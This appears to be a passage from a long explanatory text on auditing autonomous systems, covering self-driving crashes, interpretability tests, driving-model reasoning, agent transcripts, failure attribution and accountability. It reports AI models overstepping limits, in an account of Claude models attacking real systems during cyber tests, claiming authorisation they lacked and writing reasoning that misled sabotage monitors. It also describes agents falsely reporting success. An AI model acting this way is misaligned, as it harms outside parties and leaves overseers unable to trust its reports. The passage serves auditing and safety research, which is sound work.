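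Eight days after the crash, Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 the company agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

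### Texas, 2026

Vehicle data can also show whether a person or the software was in control. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data showed that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was going over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

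Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* summarises the criminal complaint. Investigators recovered the airbag module's data, camera footage, and the steering, brake and accelerator inputs. They allege that the driver held the pedal down for about six seconds and never braked in the last minute. They found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or misplaced floor mat. Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) reports that the family's lawsuit against Tesla and the driver alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated by itself. The pedal data and the inspection are strong evidence that the car did not accelerate by itself.

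The data don't show why the driver pressed the pedal. He told medical staff that he had passed out, but the complaint cites tests that found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. It also cites phone searches in which he complained that the software was too timid. A court will have to weigh this evidence.

The cause of the car's steering is less clear than the cause of its speed. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that the acceleration disabled the system, but according to the complaint, a driver who overrides the system with the accelerator takes over the speed while the software keeps steering. The complaint also says that the software had signalled and begun a left turn, and that the wheel straightened as the pedal went down. The driver could have straightened the wheel, or the network could have abandoned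 the turn because the car was now going too fast for it. A log of the force the driver applied to the wheel would help to distinguish these explanations.

If the network did straighten the wheel, the data would show the angle it commanded and the images it received, and Tesla could rerun the network on those images. But the data would not show whether the network failed to detect the houses ahead, or detected them and still found no better path. The Tempe record listed each change in classification, but a network that goes directly from images to steering produces no such list, so an auditor has to find a substitute.

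### Heat maps and altered inputs

The most familiar substitute is a saliency map, a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect the network's output. Software can produce one by blurring each small region in turn and measuring how much the output changes. If the map for the delivery robot highlights the door, an auditor still can't tell whether the network was checking if the door was open or using the door frame as a landmark.

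Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps for networks that play video games. In 90 papers they found 46 claims based on these maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some explanations themselves by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and the map often lights up at a "tunnel" through the wall. To test the popular explanation that the network has learned to aim at tunnels, they shifted the bricks sideways. The bright area should have followed the tunnel, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew brighter when it moved right.

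In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own figure. Changing the score in various ways made the network play worse to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. The network can therefore behave differently even when its maps look alike. Atrey and colleagues tested only two games and one type of network, but this is enough to show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong. They recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

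In the delivery robot experiment, the auditor changes one part of the recorded input and runs the network again. The numbers below are invented.

| Input | Door | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded: reading "open", door shut in the image | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Notice board erased from the image | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Door changed to open in the image | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Reading changed to "shut" | 0.17 | 0.83 |

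Here the network relied on the sensor reading, and the door in the picture had almost no effect on its output. The auditor found something similar for the planner, which had also relied on an old reading. This result applies only to this input, though, and the network may weight the two sources differently in a brighter corridor. The test can also miss a dependence. If the reading and the picture had both shown an open door, changing either one alone might have had little effect because the other was enough, so the auditor would have to change both.

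The notice board is a control that shows how much the output varies when nothing relevant has changed. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports an experiment on driving models that read images and text. Masking an object that should have determined the decision changed the models' decisions about as much as masking an irrelevant one. Human drivers changed their decisions only when the relevant object was masked. An auditor who had masked only that object would have concluded that the models understood it.

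The edited picture also has to look real, because a network may react to traces of editing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from driving scenes and had five people rate three removal tools. The best tool also erased shadows and reflections. The team still discarded some results, such as those where the glare of a removed car's tail light remained.

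### Searching for avoidable failures

Altering the input explains one decision, but the hospital will also want to know where else the controller would fail. To find out, a tester can generate many states in a simulator, run the controller from each, and use a planner to check whether the goal was reachable from there. A controller fails avoidably in a state *s* if its run from *s* misses the goal but some plan from *s* reaches it. In all the states below, the robot is in the corridor with the medicine.

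| State | Controller | Cheapest plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | Takes the door, delivers | Door, cost 3 | Pass |
| Door shut, reading "shut" | Takes the detour, delivers | Detour, cost 6 | Pass |
| Door shut, reading "open" | Drives to the door, stops | Detour, cost 6 | Avoidable failure |
| Door shut, detour closed | Stops | None | Unavoidable failure |

Without the planner, the last two rows would look the same. The tester can also flag deliveries that succeed much less efficiently than they could. To find more failures, the software can make small changes to a state in which the controller does badly, since failures often occur in similar states.

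The planner in this test is given the true state, whereas the controller has only its inputs. In the third row, the camera showed the shut door, so a better controller could have avoided the failure. If the camera had been broken, no controller could have detected that the door was shut, and the verdict would be unfair. The test also uses a written model to decide which goals are reachable, so errors in that model can lead to wrong verdicts.

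For cars, researchers can construct difficult situations even without a planner. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 driving scenes. The most responsive of the four driving models tested planned a path that responded appropriately to the hazard in only 31.8 per cent of the scenes. A language model judged the responses, and none of the driving models had seen generated images in training, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would miss a real cyclist. The test still gives engineers a list of scenes to investigate.

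### Plans inside the network

A network without a written plan may still form one internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the player has to look ahead. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

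Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stored two things for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity at a square and predict what will happen there. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move. In some puzzles, the network seemed to start with an obvious route, detect that it was blocked, and switch to a longer one.

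A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activity. A probe learns a vector *w* for each possible prediction, such as "the player will never step here". Adding it to the activity *g* at a square,

*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

should make the network plan accordingly. They built puzzles with a short and a long route, and used such changes to try to make the network take the long one. For the player's own route, this worked in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. For the route of a box, it worked in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent. Vectors from untrained probes succeeded in about a third of cases or fewer.

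*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of a Sokoban network, traces the plan to particular channels, which are separate layers of the network's internal grid. The paper reports that some channels hold moves for later, so the plans for two boxes can cross the same square at different times. Changing these channels changed the network's moves more reliably than the earlier probes had.

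Decoding a plan is the closest thing to recovering the missing steps of the audit. A decoded plan contains predictions that an auditor can compare with events, and sometimes a route that the network evaluated and rejected. But Sokoban is unusually well suited to this method, because the network's internal grid matches the board square by square and the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would look like. A hospital robot's camera image has no such grid. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

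### Written reasons from driving models

Some driving models generate a written reason, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", before they output a path. To train one, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) pairs each driving decision with only those causes that were visible beforehand. An auditor can quote the written reason as the car's reason only if it is true of the scene, the path matches it, and the path depends on it.

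In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked the first two conditions by hand on 150 outputs of a successor model, Alpamayo 1.5. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they described the scene wrongly, for example by placing a car from the next lane straight ahead. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving, but the difference in safety suggests that a mismatch between reason and path is worth investigating.

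Manalu and colleagues tested whether the path depends on the reason. They kept the images the same, edited the model's own text and had it produce a new path. Any change in the text might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The remaining shifts were small. For AutoVLA, deleting the text moved the path by an average of 0.45 metres on one set of scenes, while inserting a decision from another scene moved it by only 0.01 metres. For Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text had almost no effect, but rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres, which was still less than a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras.

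They also compared the direction each model stated with the direction it took. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, slightly under half. The second figure may overstate the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended sideways, and Yu and colleagues point out that an ordinary bend can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. A car that nudges left within its lane on a road that curves right would count as a contradiction.

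The text AutoVLA generates nearly always agrees with the path it plans, but changing the text hardly changes the path. They probably agree because both follow from the same images. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs built so that the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Agreement between a reason and an action is therefore poor evidence that the reason produced the action.

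Yu and colleagues cite a simulator study that found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does influence its actions, while that of ORION, another driving model, doesn't. This fits the pattern Manalu and colleagues found when they edited the text. In some models the reasoning influences the actions, but only partly, so an auditor has to measure the influence in the model being audited.

A driving model can plan better paths without giving better reasons for them. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and how the car would behave if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models'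 scores on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of their paths, but with so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Training can make a driving model's stated reasons more consistent with the scene and its path. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to spot contradictions between the scene, the reasoning and the path, and rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. Fully consistent outputs rose to 61.4 per cent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. They report that the driving model trained for consistency responded to the added hazards, in both its reasoning and its path, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5, but this is weak evidence because it amounts to about five scenes against three. They acknowledge that a model can write a consistent explanation and still compute its path some other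 way.

If the delivery robot had written "taking the door because it is open", the auditor should test that explanation as a hypothesis. The auditor could change the sensor reading and rerun the network to see whether the choice depended on the door being open. In a separate test, the auditor could replace the sentence with "taking the detour because the door is shut" to see whether the choice depended on what the robot wrote.

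### The case for learned controllers

Defenders of learned controllers can reply that auditing a planner is less useful than it looks. The planner's explanation was correct under its model, but the robot still drove up to a shut door. In Tempe, people wrote the rules that discarded the woman's earlier positions and ignored jaywalkers. Someone could have read those rules beforehand, but nobody corrected them in time. A wrong written model may be more dangerous than an opaque network if its clear explanations lead people to stop checking it.

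A network's record can also be more complete than a planner's, because it contains the raw images, while the planner's state contains only the facts that someone chose to include. An auditor can use the images to answer questions that no engineer anticipated, such as whether the door was shut at 14:03:41.

The other advantage is that engineers can test a network on thousands of recorded and simulated situations without first agreeing on a description of the world. Suppose it passes 3,000 shut-door tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the rate is probably lower. A hospital that wants late deliveries to be rare may value this evidence more than an explanation of one late delivery.

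But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble the hospital. Three thousand tests with up-to-date readings don't show how the network handles a reading that is almost thirteen minutes old. Engineers can also test a planner this way, so the argument for large-scale testing applies equally to both kinds of system. The point about hidden errors is stronger, but it also has a limit. Once the Tempe crash had exposed the bad rules, Uber could change them individually. An engineer who finds that a network trusts old readings has no line to correct, and has to retrain the network and check that nothing else got worse.

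### Letting a network propose and a checker decide

A well-established mixed design is meant to keep the network's skill and restore some of the written rules. The network proposes an action, and a small explicit program accepts or refuses it. Temel cites the Simplex architecture, in which a backup controller takes over when the main one behaves unexpectedly, and ModelPlex, which checks that a running system stays within verified limits. Yu and colleagues cite car monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and hand control to a fallback controller.

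In the hospital, the checker might have a single rule: the robot may go through the door only if a reading less than 30 seconds old shows that the door is open. The checker would log the following for the failed delivery.

| Proposal | Score | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.62 | Reading 12 minutes 41 seconds old; limit 30 seconds | Refused |
| Detour | 0.38 | No rule against it | Accepted |

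The robot would have delivered the medicine. The record would also contain a precondition, a rejected option and the reason for rejecting it, none of which the network alone could provide. The auditor still wouldn't know why the network preferred the door, but that matters less when the preference doesn't decide the outcome.

The checker can only apply the rules it has, and it needs reliable facts to do so. If it gets them from the same learned perception as the controller, both can be wrong. In Tempe, a checker that relied on the predicted paths would have found nothing in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before the impact. Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking would have been a more independent check, but Uber had switched them off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety.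 Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's systems on.

Yu and colleagues' own checker compares the path with the written reason instead of with the world. Giving it information about the lanes made it more accurate, and it flagged most of the unsafe paths that contradicted their reasons. But it can't catch a path that matches a bad reason, and it often raised false alarms. False alarms are a serious weakness in a checker that controls a vehicle, because they put engineers under pressure to weaken it. Uber's one-second suppression of braking was a response to false alarms.

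## Auditing a language-model agent that plans in text

A language-model agent is also a neural network, but it looks much easier to audit than a controller that only outputs scores. The agent is a language model that repeatedly writes text, calls a tool such as a door sensor or a database, and reads the result. The log, called the transcript, contains a plan in plain English and often a reason for each step.

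Suppose the hospital puts such an agent in charge of the delivery robot. After the failed delivery, its transcript includes these entries.

| Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: collect the medicine, then take the shortest open route | The model wrote this plan | Whether the plan guided later choices |
| Tool call: read the door sensor | The agent requested a reading | Why it did so |
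| Tool result: "open", reading of 13:51:00 | The tool returned this text | Whether the door was open |
| Reason: the door is open, so the shorter route is best | The model wrote this sentence | Whether the choice depended on it |
| Tool call: go through door | The agent sent the command | Whether the robot moved |
| Tool result: timed out | The tool returned this text | What stopped the robot |
| Final message: the ward has its medicine | The model wrote this message | Whether it is true |

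The calls and results are good evidence if the software around the model recorded them. If the agent keeps its own log, they are only more text from the model. The plan, the reason and the final message are claims, and the final message is false.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this a silent failure, meaning that the agent misses its goal but reports no error and answers fluently. They studied simulated customer-service agents, whose success depends on the final state of a database. A language model that read the transcripts labelled 99 per cent of the runs as failures, so its labels were nearly useless. An auditor should therefore check the actual outcome, in this case by asking the ward.

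Logging every call doesn't solve this problem. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, give the example of an agent that writes a research paper and reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. They propose storing each claim as a separate record, linked to the exact value meant to support it and to the result of a check. In the delivery example, the claim "the ward has its medicine" would need a link to a sensor reading or a nurse's confirmation, and the missing link would show that the claim was unsupported.

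The transcript also has to include everything the model read. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), logs that contain only the agents' outputs often leave the cause of a failure ambiguous, and adding the full inputs largely removes the ambiguity. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5 per cent in locating failures from using full logs.

### Reconstructing four incidents from transcripts

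In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed reconstruction of four incidents in which its Claude language models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Finding the incidents was difficult even though the company had the transcripts. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some relevant runs, and a fourth was found later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other case of similar or greater severity.

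Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. The company withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

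The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository, where fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the signs of a real network by showing separate copies of it each tool result from the run in isolation. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified only three results, about 1 per cent, as such signs in its reasoning. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

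Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief explained the behaviour. It edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and had the model continue many times. When Anthropic added evidence that the network was real, the model wrote that its target might be real more often, rising from about 11 to 88 per cent of continuations, but the rate of harmful action stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reduced that rate to zero, and the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of those continuations.

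If the model had acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the action less common. The results fit better with a model that continued as long as a simulation remained possible. A reminder of which systems were in scope had a similarly fragile effect. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent when it had read the reminder three turns earlier.

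In another incident, the stated reason matched the behaviour much better. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Anthropic edited this transcript too.

| Change to the transcript | Continuations that acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
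| Operator's instruction prohibiting access | 0% |

The choice depended on permission, as the model's reasoning suggested, but the model almost never examined whether it had permission. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, the model answered 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised. When asked who had authorised it, the model acknowledged every time that it had no authorisation for a real company's system.

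A single transcript can also make a model look more cautious than it is. In one run, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

The transcripts and experiments establish which commands the models sent, what evidence they had received, and which changes to that evidence altered their behaviour. Anthropic's descriptions of the behaviour as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" are judgements based on these findings. The company did not establish whether Mythos 5 in any sense knew that the network was real. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences produced signs of "real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation, but the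 tool's output can be fabricated, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. The model's answers also varied with how the question was asked. They acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time normally and 27 per cent of the time when the question came as a private note.

Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access for a separate investigation. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the other methods because researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is strange because relying on written reasoning led to the mistaken account in July, and the edited transcripts did much to correct it.

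### Other evidence on written reasoning

Models also seem to check their own reasoning less than other text. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment that presented the same wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented as coming from one of these other sources. An early mistake in an agent's reasoning may therefore survive many later steps that appear to review it.

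Older studies reached similar conclusions. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) summarises 2025 research in which reasoning models used hints to reach an answer but mentioned them in their reasoning only a minority of the time. In work from 2023, models often gave the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted their reasoning, and some explanations left out factors that had influenced the answer. The studies of driving models also found that written reasons only partly influence the planned path.

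An auditor can still use written reasoning to decide what to test, and it sometimes contains an admission. But it can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It is safer to have at least one reviewer judge the calls and results without seeing the reasoning.

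### Finding the step that caused the failure

Transcripts can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the faulty step. The standard benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent language-model systems. Three experts labeled the agent and the step responsible for each failure (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025).

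They define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run after somebody corrects the mistake of agent *i* at step *t* and adjusts the later steps accordingly. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. The experts applied this definition by reading the logs, without running the corrected versions. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log. They were initially uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed these until they agreed.

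Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the error. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent at fault, with 53.5 per cent accuracy. Giving it one step at a time worked best for identifying the step, but accuracy was only 14.2 per cent, compared with about 11.6 per cent for random guessing.

Methods have improved considerably since then. Naagarajan and Streif list the best published step accuracy as 52 per cent on the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 28 per cent on its hand-built system, where logs are longer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.6 and 34.5 per cent for a method called SOAP, which uses a small model with 9 billion parameters. The same model scored only 17.5 and 11.5 per cent when simply asked to read the whole log, so the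 gain came from the method rather than a larger model.

SOAP addresses the problem that the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. It first gives each step a score S for how unusual the model's internal representation of it is. It then uses the model's attention, which measures how much each step draws on earlier ones, to make a step more suspect if suspicious later steps depend on it. The final score is S + γB, where B is the weighted average score of those later steps and γ sets how much they count.

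The following example uses invented scores and γ = 0.5. Step 2 depends entirely on step 1, and step 3 depends 75 per cent on step 1 and 25 per cent on step 2.

| Step | S | B | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accepts an old door reading | 3 | (1 × 2 + 0.75 × 4) / 1.75 = 2.86 | 4.43 |
| 2. Sends the robot to the door | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3. Repeats the failed command | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The third step has the highest score on its own, but the first has the highest final score. The published results are promising but rest on few logs. The test set for the hand-built system had only 29, so a score of 34.5 per cent is about ten correct answers. SOAP also needs some labelled logs to choose its settings, although it doesn't train on them.

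Scores on these benchmarks can reflect how their developers built them. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failures. Its developers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know where each error is. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), no reasoning appears after the inserted error in one part of this benchmark, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7 per cent of the time there. The same rule would be useless in a hospital.

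### When no single step is decisive

Naagarajan and Streif question whether most failures have a decisive step. They replayed failed customer-service runs to find the first action that put the goal out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent) had one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. Benchmarks of such failures usually label the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, so a method that always names the last step was correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on three of their test sets.

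The share depends heavily on the agent and the task. It was 2.3 per cent for one agent on retail tasks and 36.4 per cent for the same agent on airline tasks. For a different agent on telecom tasks it was 87.4 per cent.

The failed delivery has no decisive step in this sense, because the robot could still have taken the detour after the time-out. But under Zhang and colleagues' definition, choosing the door was a decisive error, because choosing the detour would have led to success. Each answer is correct under its own definition, so an audit report should state which definition it uses.

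Errors can also combine. Suppose the agent accepts the old door reading and also misreads the ward number. If it still misreads the ward number after someone corrects the door reading, correcting either mistake alone won't save the delivery. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, which average what each correction adds over every order of making them. In either order, the first correction adds nothing and the second raises the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, so each mistake gets 50 points. This equal causal influence doesn't make the two mistakes equally blameworthy. The method has passed tests only on synthetic cases with known answers.

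### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

A diagnosis is more convincing if acting on it changes the result. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office of an online retailer and collected 62 failed runs. A language model reads each run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also does this with the original action, because some runs would succeed on a second attempt anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates. If four of five runs succeed with the replacement and one of five without it, the score is 60 percentage points.

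Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of the 13 models, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. In one run, most models rewrote an incomplete email to the customer, and nearly all of their continuations succeeded. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and all five of its continuations failed.

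Agreement among models about which step was faulty was a poor predictor of whether a repair worked. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87 per cent of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original mistake, because a later action can compensate for an earlier mistake.

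These experiments depend on restoring the earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored 24 saved states several times each, and copies of the same state always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it as well removed all the differences.

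An auditor should first replay the run unchanged and check that it matches the original. If a hosted model's outputs vary, the auditor can instead sample many continuations and compare how often an action occurs. Anthropic's experiments used this second method. In the longer ones, another Claude model simulated the tools' results, and the company acknowledges that this may have led to unrepresentative behaviour.

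### Having separate software check the plan

An auditor can check whether a plan is valid without knowing why a model wrote it. The hospital can therefore have the language model write its plan in a formal language, such as PDDL, and have a plan validator check it before the robot moves. The hospital can still use the model to interpret requests, and the auditor again has the written preconditions that the earlier audit relied on.

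| Attempt | Plan from the language model | Validator's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up medicine, move to corridor, deliver | Invalid at step 3: robot not in ward |
| 2 | Pick up medicine, move to corridor, go through door, deliver | Valid, cost 6 |

The software returns the failed precondition to the model, which tries again. An ordinary planner can also compute the minimum cost, so the auditor can compare the door with the detour without relying on the model's explanation. Such restrictions can also improve performance, as they did in Albinhassan and colleagues' household experiments.

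A plan can also consist of waypoints, which are positions that a vehicle should pass in order. In December 2025, NASA used a language model to plan drives for the Perseverance rover as waypoints, and separate software checked them. Each stretch between two waypoints is a step that a checker can test against a map and a model of the vehicle. If a drive goes wrong, the auditor can find the divergence by comparing the rover's actual position with the next waypoint.

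The second plan in the table would still have sent the robot to a shut door, because the validator accepts "door open" if the initial state contains it. The design is even weaker if the language model also writes the goal or the initial state. The model could turn an old message about the door into a current fact, and the plan would still pass validation. The believed state should therefore come from sensors, with the age of each reading recorded, and people should write and approve the domain model. If a language model has to supply the goal, as in UniPlan, the user can confirm it before the robot leaves.

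Many office tasks have no such formal model, but a second language model can review each action before the agent carries it out. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs in progress and replace at most one irreversible action, such as a refund. The replacements raised the success rate of failing runs by 30.6 to 45.5 points. But GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the better models at diagnosing failures afterwards, did 14.5 points worse when it had to intervene during the run. A language-model reviewer is easier to set up than a validator, but an auditor can't recompute its opinion from written rules, as they can with a validator's verdict.

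Chang and Chang propose a broader rule that no plan should go ahead, and no memory should become permanent, without a record of the claim behind it, its evidence, the tests and the verdict. Their proposal, called TRACE, is unrelated to Temel's framework of the same name. In their hypothetical example, software predicts that a flood rescue plan will succeed, but the record shows that the prediction has little support. The system holds the plan, requests a drone observation and then approves a different route. They have not yet measured whether such records improve decisions.

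These designs also make it easier to record the plans that an agent rejected. The log should show how the agent divided up the goal, which plans it dropped, and which retrieved information affected the choice. Yin and colleagues also want rejected candidates to stay in the log, because failed attempts otherwise disappear. The auditor should distinguish plans that the validator refused from plans that the model only claimed to have considered. A refusal can be proved from the log if it stores the plan, the failed precondition and the version of the domain model. When the model only wrote that it had considered a plan and decided against it, the log is evidence that it wrote the sentence, and the auditor still has to test whether the comparison affected the choice.

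## Deciding who answers for the faulty step

Suppose the door controller's log shows that the ward door closed at 13:56:00, so the sensor's reading had been wrong for six minutes when the planner used it. The auditor then knows which step was faulty, but not who should answer for it. At least four parties could have prevented the failed delivery. The sensor supplier could have made the sensor send readings more often, and the installer could have rejected old ones. The robot's manufacturer could have made the executive replan after a time-out, and the hospital could have kept the door open. To decide among them, the auditor has to know each party's duties and what it controlled.

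### Who controlled each part

| Where the fault lies | Who usually controlled it | What could point to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Human instruction | The operator who made the request | The screen showed two wards with the same name |
| Goal | The integrator, who connected the parts | The hospital renumbered its wards without telling anyone |
| Domain model | The modeller | The hospital knowingly approved the omission |
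| Believed state | The sensor supplier | The integrator set no limit on the age of readings |
| Search | The planner's developer | The integrator shortened the time limit |
| Executive | The robot's manufacturer | The integrator changed the default rules |
| Hardware or outside world | The manufacturer, or the hospital as the deploying organisation | A contractor skipped the maintenance |

The party in the middle column usually had the best chance of preventing the fault, but may have done nothing wrong. One company can have several roles. In the delivery example, the installer integrated the system and released version 12 of the model, so it also answers for the modeller's work.

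### What it takes to hold someone accountable

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. An installer that sends the hospital a log out of courtesy provides only transparency. The hospital becomes a forum when the contract obliges the installer to explain the log and lets the hospital withhold payment.

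The consequences can also come from someone other than the body that exposes the failure. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who usually can't enforce a remedy. The NTSB is similar, since it can only make recommendations. An actor may also face several forums with different standards. A court might dismiss a claim against the installer because nobody was injured, while the hospital cancels the contract because the medicine was late.

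Bovens separates accountability from control. Ordering the installer to fit a better sensor is control, while accountability requires the installer to explain its conduct. Lindberg still objects that the language of actors and forums obscures how accountability differs from other limits on power. A bigger problem for an auditor is that the definition shows whether a forum can call somebody to account, not whether they were at fault.

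To fill this gap, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) combine Bovens's definition with moral philosophy in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. In their account, anyone whose faulty action contributed to harm may count as the actor, and anyone harmed belongs in the forum. They also accept that an actor may be accountable without being directly responsible, for example because of its position or its ability to explain. A patient whose medicine came late could therefore demand an explanation from the hospital even if the installer made the mistake.

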